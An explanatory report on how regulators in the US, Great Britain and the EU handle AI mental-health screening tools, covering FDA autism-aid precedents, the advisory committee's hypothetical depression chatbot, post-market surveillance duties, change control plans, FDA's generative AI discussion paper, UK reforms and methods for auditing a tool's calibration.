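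The closest US precedent for an AI screening tool is the autism diagnosis aid. FDA created this device type (21 CFR 882.1491) in June 2021, when it granted a De Novo request from Cognoa, the maker of Canvas Dx. Later makers can use the 510(k) route. New moderate-risk types usually come with special controls, which are extra requirements for every device of that type. FDA says these controls have covered clinical data, laboratory-style testing, software, and labelling with instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical tests.

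Canvas Dx calculates a single number for each child and compares it with two thresholds to give a positive result, a negative result or no result. FDA's decision summary describes it as "an adjunct to the diagnostic process", not a stand-alone test. Moen reports that the software gave no result for 68% of the 425 children in the main study. Among the other children, about 136, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 79%.

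The 98% therefore describes only the children whom the software classified. If autistic children were as likely as the others to get no result, Canvas Dx would flag about 31 of every 100 autistic children, wrongly clear about one and leave 68 without an answer. Withholding a result can be safer than guessing, since a clinician can refer the child to a specialist. But a maker can also improve its reported accuracy by moving the thresholds apart, so that the software classifies only the easiest cases. Buyers need to know the share of patients who get no result as well as the sensitivity and specificity.

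A rival autism aid, EarliPoint, tracks a child's eye movements. In a study of 475 children, it had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 80.7% compared with expert diagnosis. These fell to 56.3% and 68.1% among children whose diagnosis the experts were unsure about. EarliPoint's figures can't be compared fairly with Canvas Dx's higher ones, which leave out most of the children in its study. EarliPoint's summary makes the bolder claim that its software "provides a diagnosis", although FDA puts both products in the same category of aids for clinicians.

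Makers can also avoid making a diagnostic claim, as makers of ADHD attention tests do. They can then focus on showing that the test measures attention properly, whereas makers of an autism diagnostic aid have to show that its results match clinicians' diagnoses. FDA calls the attention tests "attention task performance recorders". It still counts them as diagnostic devices but has not assigned them to a risk class.

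### Has FDA already authorised AI for mental health?

FDA's November 2025 briefing names autism aids as an example of mental-health diagnostics, yet it states that none of FDA's authorised AI devices was for mental health. By then, according to Moen, FDA had already authorised five of the six autism aids now on its list of AI devices. That list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, shows clearances for EarliPoint in March 2025 and Canvas Dx in April 2025.

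FDA lists both products under neurology, which is one possible explanation. But that listing does not put autism aids outside mental health, because FDA's regulations for neurological devices also cover behavioural therapy software for psychiatric disorders.

A more likely explanation is that the briefing left out the word "generative". Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, told the meeting that none of the authorised devices involved *generative* AI for mental-health conditions. Her statement fits the list, including the autism aids, which are not chatbots. However, the briefing's next sentence describes FDA's existing mental-health devices as non-AI, which suggests a larger oversight. FDA has not reconciled the two versions in either document.

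Her version still appeared to hold in September 2026, when FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries and Moen found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition on it. The list could miss some devices, because FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications. Even so, a company with an AI screening tool has a US precedent to follow, although it covers autism in children, not depression.

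### What happened to Kintsugi's application

Kintsugi hoped to extend that precedent to depression and anxiety. Its founder, Grace Chang, told the November 2025 meeting about large clinical trials and an upcoming De Novo submission. She complained that start-ups faced long regulatory cycles and could not tell whether insurers would pay. On 11 February 2026, the company announced that it was closing its commercial business because it could not secure timely clearance, according to AI Directory. Kintsugi also blamed a "distressed market" and put its total spending at $30 million.

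FDA probably never ruled on the software. Kintsugi's slides for the meeting mentioned "its FDA De Novo submission" as though it already existed, but FDA's minutes described the submission as upcoming. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi dealt with FDA for four years and spent $16 million on regulatory work, but never filed. If both spending figures are right, Kintsugi spent more than half of its money on regulatory work.

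Kintsugi's closure left no FDA decision on voice screening for depression, so the next company has no authorised wording to copy and no existing product to cite in a 510(k) application. It can use Kintsugi's released software, but must write its own intended-use statement and prove it. Hart reports in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that parts of the software could also be used outside health care, to help detect deepfake audio.

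### The advisory committee's imagined chatbot

At the November 2025 meeting, FDA asked its outside advisers, whose advice is not binding, how much evidence a broader claim should require. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the first example, a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. FDA then broadened the claim in stages, including by adding diagnosis.

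For the prescription version, the committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to rule out other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use. It also wanted the patient and clinician to have a plan in case the symptoms got worse. In trials, the committee wanted a stronger comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, and measures of daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. It also wanted makers to count the safety problems that the device missed.

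FDA next asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis. The committee would consider this only for mild depression. It wanted evidence as strong as the evidence for supervised use, long-term safety data, a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis, and identity checks to stop other people from using the product. Under FDA's existing rules, the maker would probably also need a new application.

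The committee saw a much greater risk in a chatbot that diagnosed depression by itself and then treated it. The device would have to rule out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, which members thought AI could not yet do reliably. The minutes cite no test for this judgement. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the same meeting that AI had outperformed physicians in tasks such as patient interviews, but that models gave confident answers even when a question had no correct one. To move forward with such a device, the committee said, a maker would need close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proven methods for ruling out other conditions, extensive randomised trials, and a mechanism that stopped the chatbot or brought in more care when it was uncertain.

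The last adult version diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness, and members considered it the riskiest. Each added condition gives the software more ways to confuse one disorder with another or miss a second disorder. The committee asked for several layers of assessment and for validated biological or behavioural markers, which psychiatry mostly lacks. It also worried that poorer patients would get the chatbot while others saw a clinician.

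For people aged 21 and under, the committee wanted separate designs for different stages of development, limits on use, continuous clinical oversight and large trials run with child specialists. It was strongly uncomfortable with selling such a device to young people without a prescription or letting it work autonomously.

Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned against rules that tie each product to one diagnosis or always require a prescription. People often have more than one disorder, so a product for depression alone may suit few patients. A maker can partly meet this objection by including people with several disorders in its trials while still claiming to detect only depression. Diana Zuckerman, a critic of the wellness category, argued that devices for major depression should not be on open sale because of the suicide risk.

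FDA did not ask about a product that screens people but does not treat them. Such a product avoids the risks of automated therapy, but if anyone can buy it, it must still handle users who have other illnesses or are suicidal, without a clinician present. The committee's concerns about autonomous diagnosis would therefore largely apply. According to Moen, FDA had issued no guidance specific to mental health in response to the meeting by late September 2026. FDA's August discussion paper covers generative AI devices in general.

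### What the label should tell people

The committee wanted the label to state the intended use, the specific indications, the limits and who could prescribe the device. Users should also learn:

- that they are talking to AI and not a human therapist
- what to do in a crisis, and the risks of overuse
- how the company uses their data, and what the product costs
- what data researchers used to study the device, and how they showed that it worked

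Several members also wanted the label to name the underlying AI model. This would help clinicians notice if a company had replaced the model it originally tested.

These are recommendations. For a screening tool, "How they showed that it worked" should also include sensitivity, specificity and the share of people who got no result. The label should also explain that a negative result does not rule out the condition.

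Even a good label may not change behaviour. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders could not overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. He argued that regulators might have to limit what such systems do. The MHRA asks makers to check whether typical users understand what a product is for, which is a better test than checking whether the words appear on the screen.

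### When a tool drifts beyond its stated use

A maker can keep adding features through updates until the tool no longer matches its original intended-use statement and evidence. The MHRA calls this function creep. TORTUS, for example, is an AI tool that records consultations and drafts clinical notes, and its maker has declared it a Class I device in the UK. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report on a February 2026 meeting of regulators, companies and clinicians, describes how hard it is to decide when such note-taking becomes diagnostic support. If TORTUS began to suggest psychiatric diagnoses and clinicians relied on them, it would probably move into Class IIa under the MHRA's mental-health guidance.

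Users can also use a tool beyond its purpose even if the software has not changed. A school might give an adult depression screen to 15-year-olds, or a patient might treat a positive screen as a diagnosis. A chatbot can itself go beyond its purpose, because the maker does not fully control its output. One designed to ask about depression may still offer an opinion if the user mentions hearing voices.

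Workshop participants thought disclaimers were too weak to prevent this and wanted technical limits built into the software. A screening app could, for example, withhold the score from anyone who gives an age under 22. One drawback they identified is that users blocked by these limits may switch to general-purpose chatbots that have none. Participants recommended that unregulated chatbots stop giving medical advice. The report is not MHRA policy, however, and the recommendation has no legal force.

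Cautious wording does not reliably keep a chatbot from being classed as a medical device. The MHRA can treat even an indicative diagnosis as direct diagnosis, although workshop participants thought that "You may have this disease" was less likely than "You have this disease" to make a chatbot a medical device.

Patients may not notice when a tool is used outside its intended purpose, because they seldom know what its maker tested it for. The workshop suggested that clinicians and health services act as "smoke detectors" for such use, that makers check customer reviews for signs of it, and that the UK create a way to report it.

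In the UK, the maker is responsible for keeping its claims consistent across labels, instructions and advertising. It is less clear who is responsible for harm when a tool is used outside its stated purpose. At the US meeting, a committee member, Dr Clarkson, asked whether it would be developers, clinicians or patients. Jacobson thought developers should be mainly accountable when a tool directly causes harm, but acknowledged that misuse by others complicates this. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that the organisations deploying a tool are usually liable at present, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen feared that FDA authorisation would make it harder for injured users to get redress, because companies could point to it in their defence.

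A precise statement makes responsibility easier to assign. If a clinic uses a tool on teenagers despite a clear exclusion, the clinic bears more responsibility than if the maker had written only "patients". But a company could also exclude teenagers in its statement while expecting them to use its app. The MHRA tells makers in its guidance to document reasonably foreseeable misuse and take it into account in the design, so makers still have to plan for people who are likely to ignore an exclusion.

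## What monitoring does the law require after release?

In the United States, Great Britain and the European Union, the maker of a medical device must keep collecting information about it after it goes on sale, and must act on any problems. This duty is called post-market surveillance. British and EU law require a written plan and periodic reports. US law mostly relies on the maker's own quality system, unless FDA sets stricter conditions for a particular product or type of product. None of the three sets a general timetable for checking whether a screening tool's risk estimates still match what happens to patients. The duties apply only to medical devices, so they do not cover a wellness app that claims only to help people notice dips in mood.

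### US quality-system rules

Since 2 February 2026, US device makers have had to follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which adopts the international standard ISO 13485. Makers must gather feedback, investigate complaints, analyse the results and correct the causes of defects. FDA inspectors can examine the records of this work, but makers don't routinely send them to the agency.

Complaints rarely reveal the cases a screening tool misses, since the people it wrongly clears don't know it was wrong. A maker could handle every complaint properly and still never learn how many cases its tool missed.

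Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the regulation requires a new round of verification when a device's design changes, but not when its performance drifts. The performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change.

When FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, industry groups opposed new rules. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the agency that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. AdvaMed preferred an approach based on risk and existing quality systems. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, gave a similar response and said that makers already collect real-world data, including device logs, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

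That argument is weaker for psychiatric screening than for endoscopes. A log can show that a tool flagged 12% of its users last month, but not how many of them were depressed. To find out, the maker needs clinicians' diagnoses, including for some people the tool did not flag.

### Extra US duties for particular devices

FDA can require more monitoring through special controls. An FDA official gave the agency's advisers the example of software that uses health records and laboratory tests to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Makers of such software must develop and carry out a plan for managing its performance after release, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in device and drug regulation.

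A voice tool for depression would be a new type of device, so FDA could require a similar plan when it created the type.

FDA can also order a study of a device already on sale, under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) describes this power as an existing way to monitor AI. The power covers Class II and III devices that meet certain criteria, including devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences and devices that FDA expects many children to use. A suicide-risk tool could meet the first of these criteria, and an autism aid could meet the second. The maker must submit a study plan within 30 days of the order.

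FDA must first notice a reason to issue one of these orders. Paragon, a US health policy think tank, wants the agency to inspect AI devices when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. It also cites former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, who thought the agency could not oversee AI after release without help from the private sector.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

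A maker that finds a problem may want to retrain its model. If a change to a device with 510(k) clearance could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally needs a new clearance before releasing the change. A predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews as part of the original application or a later one, lets the maker get permission in advance.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects for AI devices. The guidance is nonbinding, but Congress wrote the plans themselves into law in 2022. A plan has three parts:

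1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for making and testing each change, with the results it must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

For the voice tool, a plan might allow retraining on recordings from new models of phone. The protocol could require the new version to reach 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity on recordings from 600 people whom clinicians had already interviewed. The maker could release the new version under the plan only if it passed, keeping the results on file. The maker could not use the plan to extend the tool from adults to teenagers, because that would change whom the tool was for.

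An authorised plan binds the maker to its terms, but having one is optional. The plan covers changes the maker intends to make, so a plan to test every new version doesn't by itself require anyone to check whether the old version still works.

### Plans and reports in Great Britain and the European Union

Great Britain's current post-market surveillance regulations took effect on 16 June 2025 and apply to devices with either UK or EU certification. Every maker needs a surveillance plan, even for a Class I device that no outside body has checked. The plan must explain how the maker will collect and assess information from the device's use, and which indicators and thresholds will prompt it to reassess whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks.

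The EU's Medical Device Regulation imposes very similar duties in Articles 83 to 86. It also requires makers to follow up the device's clinical performance after release, or to justify not doing so. For a screening tool, a calibration audit fits naturally into this follow-up.

Makers then summarise what they have found in a report, whose frequency depends on the device's risk class:

| Risk class | Great Britain | European Union |
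|---|---|---|
| I | At least every three years | When necessary |
| IIa | At least every two years | At least every two years |
| IIb and III | At least every year | At least every year |

Reports for Class IIa and above are called periodic safety update reports. They cover the maker's conclusions about benefits and risks, how many devices it has sold and, where practicable, who uses them and how often. In the EU, the maker of a Class IIa tool gives the report to the independent body that certified the tool, and to national authorities if they ask. In Great Britain, the MHRA can demand a copy.

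Because the UK and the EU classify software differently, the same tool may have different reporting deadlines in each. A questionnaire tool that is Class I in the UK would need a report there every three years, but as a Class IIa device in the EU it would need one every two years. A suicide-risk tool in EU Class III would need a report every year.

A maker has to follow its monitoring plan, but it also largely decides what the plan measures. One company might track the share of flagged users whose doctors confirm depression. Another might track crashes, complaints and app-store ratings, which provide little evidence of accuracy. An outside body might reject the second plan if it looked closely, but for a Class I device no outside body would review the plan in advance.

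### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include appropriate accuracy, human oversight and good data governance. Organisations that use the system, such as clinics, must also monitor it according to its instructions and tell the provider about certain risks.

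Article 72 of the AI Act lets a device maker add the Act's monitoring elements to its existing surveillance plan instead of running a separate system, as long as the protection is equivalent. The Act also has a counterpart to the US change plan. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger a new assessment.

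These rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the date to 2 August 2028. Tools already on the market by then are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their makers significantly change the design. A company could therefore gain by launching before the deadline, although a tool that changes often would not keep the exemption for long.

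In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate revision of device law that would move medical devices to another part of the Act. The high-risk requirements would then apply to device makers only through later measures under device law. In the meantime, the duties in the Medical Device Regulation apply.

### One app over a year

Suppose the invented voice app that "flags possible depression" goes on sale in the US, Great Britain and the EU on 1 January 2027. The FDA has put it in Class II through the De Novo route, with no special control on monitoring, and it is Class IIa in the other two.

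By launch, the maker needs a surveillance plan for Great Britain and the EU. In the United States it needs procedures for feedback and complaints, but no separate plan. In all three places, it collects complaints, records of technical faults and reports from clinicians throughout the year. It also follows research on similar products for its British and EU plans.

In May, a phone company changes how its microphones filter background noise. The share of users the app flags rises from 12% to 18%. The maker has to investigate, but the rise alone does not show that the app has become less accurate. More users might be depressed, or the app might be detecting people it used to miss. The maker follows up a sample of users, finds that most of the extra flags are false alarms, and decides to retrain the model.

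In September, the new version is ready. If the US change plan covers retraining for new audio conditions, the maker runs the agreed tests, files the results and releases the update. Otherwise, the maker must decide whether the update needs a new FDA clearance. In Great Britain and the EU, the maker must involve the outside body that certified the app if the change is substantial.

By the end of December, the position is as follows, assuming that no serious incident has occurred:

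| | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker has written | Complaint and investigation records, and test results for the update | The same records, a surveillance plan and data for the first safety report | The same as in Great Britain, plus a plan for clinical follow-up |
| What it has had to send | Its annual FDA registration, which contains no performance data | Details of a substantial change, to its approved body | Details of a substantial change, to its notified body |
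| Who may inspect the records | FDA, when it chooses | The approved body and MHRA | The notified body, at least once a year, and national authorities |
| When the first periodic report is due | Never, by default | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2028 |

Great Britain and the EU have rules on significant increases in less serious incidents. The false alarms might have triggered a trend report to the authorities there if the maker counted them as incidents and judged that they affected the balance of benefit and risk. Otherwise, all three regulators could finish the year without receiving any figures on the app's accuracy. The maker would have met its routine duties even though 50% more users received a flag from May until the update.

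### When another company's model is inside

The maker in that example controlled its own model. Many newer products send the user's words to another company's large language model, such as one from OpenAI or Google. That company can update the model, change its safety filters or withdraw it. After an update or filter change, the same answers from the same patient may produce a different result, even though the device maker has changed nothing.

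Rules triggered by the maker's own changes work poorly when someone else develops the model. The maker may not know that there is a change to assess. It also can't easily describe the change in a predetermined plan, because the model's developer may not yet have decided what to change. British and EU surveillance duties apply continuously, so they cover these changes too, but a report every two years is infrequent compared with model updates.

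Makers have partial remedies. A contract can fix the model version and require notice before it changes, although developers eventually retire old versions. A maker can also rerun a fixed set of test cases. Innolitics, the consultancy that published *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), asked FDA in October 2024 whether repeating a test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud provider. Nightly tests would detect a change in how the model handles those cases, but not a change in who uses the tool or whether users have begun to describe their symptoms in ways the test cases did not include.

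The EU AI Act puts some responsibility on the model's developer. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components. Neither article requires the developer to keep an old version running for a depression screening tool that depends on it.

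US regulators have little experience with such products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that FDA had authorised any device with generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, pointing to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc uses a language model to talk to the patient, while a fixed protocol sets the clinical rules. That design limits the effect of a change in the model.

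### FDA's discussion paper: two measures of risk

FDA addressed the problem of changing models in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper is not policy, but a spokesperson for FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency wants responses to the paper to inform later guidance.

The paper rates each function of a device on two scales. The first runs from information that does not direct the user, to information that directs an action, to software that acts under a clinician's supervision, to software that acts alone. The second rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports that, on the grid these scales form, FDA put advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone near the bottom and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain near the top, even though both are only information.

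A tool that gives a psychiatrist a depression score would rank fairly low on the first scale, and one that tells a user to seek emergency help would rank higher. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. The agency is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an answer.

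Conversations complicate the rating because a chatbot may begin with general information about low mood and gradually start telling the user what to do. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA also recognises that a tool can cause harm by escalating too often or too rarely. For a screening tool, both missed crises and needless emergency calls therefore matter.

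Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to FDA's three risk classes. A company could therefore place a depression chatbot on the grid and still not know what to submit.

### Testing before and after release

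Before release, FDA would assess whether a device has the skills it needs, in a process loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. The first stage, benchmarking, would run the finished product through standard test cases. The ten proposed areas of testing include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and performing consistently for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. A tool that expressed false confidence would fail on safety.

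The second stage tests the device in more realistic conditions. A maker might try it on old patient data, run it alongside clinicians without showing them the results, or test it with actors playing patients. Riskier devices might need a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

After release, the paper suggests three kinds of monitoring:

- repeating the benchmarks and comparing the results with the original thresholds
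- having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for a decline or drift in performance

These methods catch different failures. Repeated benchmarks could show that an update had made a chatbot slower to recognise suicidal statements. Clinicians reading real conversations might notice that users mention suicide in slang that the benchmark lacks. But they can't be sure from a transcript whether someone the tool cleared was depressed, so reviewers would also need to interview some users.

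FDA also asks whether software could supervise some of the monitoring. That would make it possible to check far more conversations, but an AI reviewer might miss the same problems as the model it checks. The paper's testing principles call for independent judges, including when the judge is a language model.

The maker would be mainly responsible for monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, though clinicians, hospitals, insurers and others might have a role. FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to a tool, from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA approval before release. Predetermined change control plans are one option between the two.

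For products built on another company's model, the paper raises the idea of a voluntary master file. The model's developer would give FDA confidential information, which device makers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. The file might cover the model's training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups and promises to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

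A promise to announce updates would help a device maker more than anything else on that list, because the maker would know when to test again. But FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A developer with many other customers may see little reason to file anything for a few psychiatric tools.

### Should makers prove less before release?

The most contested question FDA asks in the paper is whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in exchange for stronger monitoring after release.

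Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports requiring less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model in one group of people, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and that the cost of early evidence can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Kintsugi's closure somewhat supports the concern about cost.

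By contrast, Public Citizen's position on mental-health devices implies that a maker should understand how its product drifts before patients rely on it. In comments that predate the discussion paper, it called for FDA's evaluation to include data on how a system's inputs and outputs drift over time. It also wanted new devices of this kind to start in Class III.

Makers can test for some drift before release by running the tool on recordings from several past years or comparing its results across successive versions of the underlying model. If the results vary widely, FDA has a good reason to refuse the application or demand tighter controls. These tests cannot cover models that do not yet exist, so they do not replace monitoring after release.

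Monitoring also works much better for common conditions than for rare outcomes. Harris and colleagues' figures for the VA imply about 34 suicides a year per 100,000 patients. If a suicide-risk tool had 100,000 users with that rate, a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% would mean it flagged 17 of the 34 people who died instead of 20. Chance could easily produce that difference in a single year, even if the maker learned of every death. A maker could detect a similar decline in a depression screen with a few hundred follow-up interviews. The trade is therefore more reasonable for a depression screen that reports to a clinician than for a tool that people use alone to judge their risk of suicide.

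FDA would also need to enforce its part of the trade. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, whereas those for testing before release seem to fit existing procedures. FDA has suggested, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, that later data could resolve some uncertainty about a device's effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to rely on later data this way in practice. The sepsis software shows that FDA can already require monitoring for a new device type, so at least some of the trade may not need a new law.

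The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest US business federation, supported the two scales but asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It warned FDA not to turn the grid into a new classification system by default or create sharp boundaries that companies would design around. It also objected to treating every tool for patients as riskier, arguing that a tool that gathers information for a later appointment poses less risk than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

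The Chamber's distinction makes sense if the appointment happens, but people who use a screening app may not have one, especially if the app has wrongly reassured them.

Guidance could take years. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance later still. Some makers did not have to wait for that guidance, because FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had written them into law. Early decisions on individual products may again shape the rules before general guidance exists.

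### What the UK plans to change

The UK has reached a similar conclusion through a different process. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs say the public is enthusiastic about the technology but wants accountability to remain clear.

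The Commission concluded that current regulation suits products that change little and that regulators can assess at one point in time. HTN's health technology news report *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the Commission's main proposals on monitoring. Makers would report more regularly on how AI devices perform and have a process for telling regulators when performance declines. The MHRA would also improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report problems with medicines and devices.

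In the invented app's year, the number of false alarms rose without a regulator necessarily finding out. A duty to report declining performance would address that gap. But if makers could choose their own measures and thresholds, as they largely can in today's surveillance plans, a company that measured little would rarely have to report a decline.

The Commission also recommended a staged route to market. A maker could first release a product under extra controls, through health services that had shown they were ready to use AI safely, and gather the evidence for full authorisation there. This resembles FDA's proposed trade, but it limits how many people use the product while its accuracy remains uncertain. The staged route would suit a tool for NHS clinics better than a phone app that anyone can download.

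The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants the MHRA to approve planned changes in advance to help makers keep their models up to date. Its members had already discussed combining such plans with surveillance, according to *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026). This would fix a weakness of plans that cover only changes, because makers would also have to gather evidence on how their products performed between changes.

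Under other recommendations, contracts between makers and health services would set out each side's responsibilities, so that frontline staff do not have to do all the monitoring. Makers that broke the rules could face fines. In earlier research for the Commission, 65% of respondents thought that post-market surveillance needed to improve.

On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on regulating AI. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out priorities and first steps for carrying them out. Acceptance is a political commitment and does not change the law. Makers must follow the post-market surveillance regulations that took effect in June 2025 until Parliament or ministers amend them.

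The MHRA and NICE opened the AI in Mental Health Airlock on 23 November. It is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators examine how to assess new products before settling on general rules. The project builds on the Commission's recommendations and is part of the second phase of a programme funded by the research charity Wellcome. Clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness will also take part.

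The MHRA has invited companies to apply and expects the work to produce practical lessons on evidence and safeguards. NICE can use the Airlock to try new evaluation methods without affecting its live decisions about products. Screening tools would be useful test cases, because their makers could work out with regulators how many users to follow up and how large a fall in accuracy should prompt action. Current British rules leave both decisions largely to the maker.

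## How is a tool's calibration audited in use?

A calibration audit checks whether the risks a tool reports match what happens to the people it assesses. Published studies more often report how well a tool ranks patients from low to high risk. But a tool can rank patients well and still report risks that are several times too high.

### Why good ranking can hide wrong risks

Researchers usually measure how well a tool ranks people with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) or the closely related c-index. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

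The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the risk of cancer in women with ovarian tumours. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new numbers would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

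A model can be weak at ranking people by risk and still predict the total number of cases fairly closely. *Bridging assessment and treatment for repeat suicidality in prisons* (2025) tested a model that predicts whether prisoners will become suicidal again within 90 days. The model's ranking was weak, with a c-index of 0.66, but it predicted 84.8 cases and 78 occurred.

How much calibration matters depends on how people use the tool. The VA's programme flags a fixed share of patients, so doubling every estimate would not change whom it flags. A clinic that assesses everyone above 10% would have far more patients to assess if the estimates doubled. Calibration also matters when a patient reads "40% risk" on a phone, because the patient has only that number to go by.

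Developers seldom check calibration. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that the original studies reported a c-index for 88% of them but assessed calibration for only 9%. Of 29 later tests on new patients, 31% assessed calibration. Because suicide and self-harm are uncommon, the developers of 41 models rebalanced their training data, for example by discarding many of the people who had not harmed themselves. This distorts the predicted risks by making the outcome look far more common than it is. Developers corrected only one of these 41 models to the real rate.

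### The measures and what they miss

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the risk that the tool reports for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person has the condition and 0 if not. N is the number of people. Two of the measures use the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and logit(p), the natural logarithm of the odds. P is the actual risk, which statistical software estimates from the outcomes.

| Measure | Formula | Ideal value | What it misses |
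|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) | Σyᵢ ÷ Σpᵢ | 1 | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Calibration intercept | a in: logit(P) = a + logit(p) | 0 | The same cancelling errors |
| Calibration slope | b in: logit(P) = a + b × logit(p) | 1 | Whether risks are too high or too low overall |
| Calibration curve | Observed share of cases, plotted against p | A diagonal line | Gives no single figure, and is unreliable where few people have a given risk |
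| Expected calibration error | Σ over groups of (group size ÷ N) × absolute gap between average p and observed share | 0 | The direction of the error, and large errors in small groups |
| Brier score | Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)² ÷ N | 0 | Whether a poor score comes from bad ranking or bad calibration |

An O:E ratio below 1 or a negative intercept means the tool's predicted risks are too high on average. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

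A model can predict the average risk well and still have a poor calibration slope. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (2026) describes a model that predicted an average dropout risk of 5.9%, when 6.9% of patients actually dropped out. That error is tolerable, but the slope was 0.595. By the study's figures, a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 15%, and a predicted 2% to about 4%. The researchers estimated the intercept and slope together, so the intercept of −0.917 seems to show overestimation even though the model slightly underestimated dropout overall. An intercept measures the overall error only when the slope is fixed at 1, as in the table, and papers do not always make clear which version they report.

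The expected calibration error can make a serious problem look trivial. Suppose a tool is perfectly calibrated for 9,900 people but assigns a 40% risk to another 100 whose real risk is 12%. The error is (100 ÷ 10,000) × 0.28, or 0.0028, even though those 100 may be the only people anyone contacts.

A Brier score, where lower is better, is informative only in comparison with the score from giving everyone the base rate, the overall share of people with the condition. That baseline score is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It is 0.16 if 20% of people are ill and 0.0099 if 1% are, so a low Brier score may show only that the condition is rare. Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*, tested an anxiety screen on 1,468 students at a different university from the one where they had built it. The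 screen had a respectable AUROC of 0.81, but its Brier score of 0.063 was worse than the 0.051 that giving every student the base rate would have scored.

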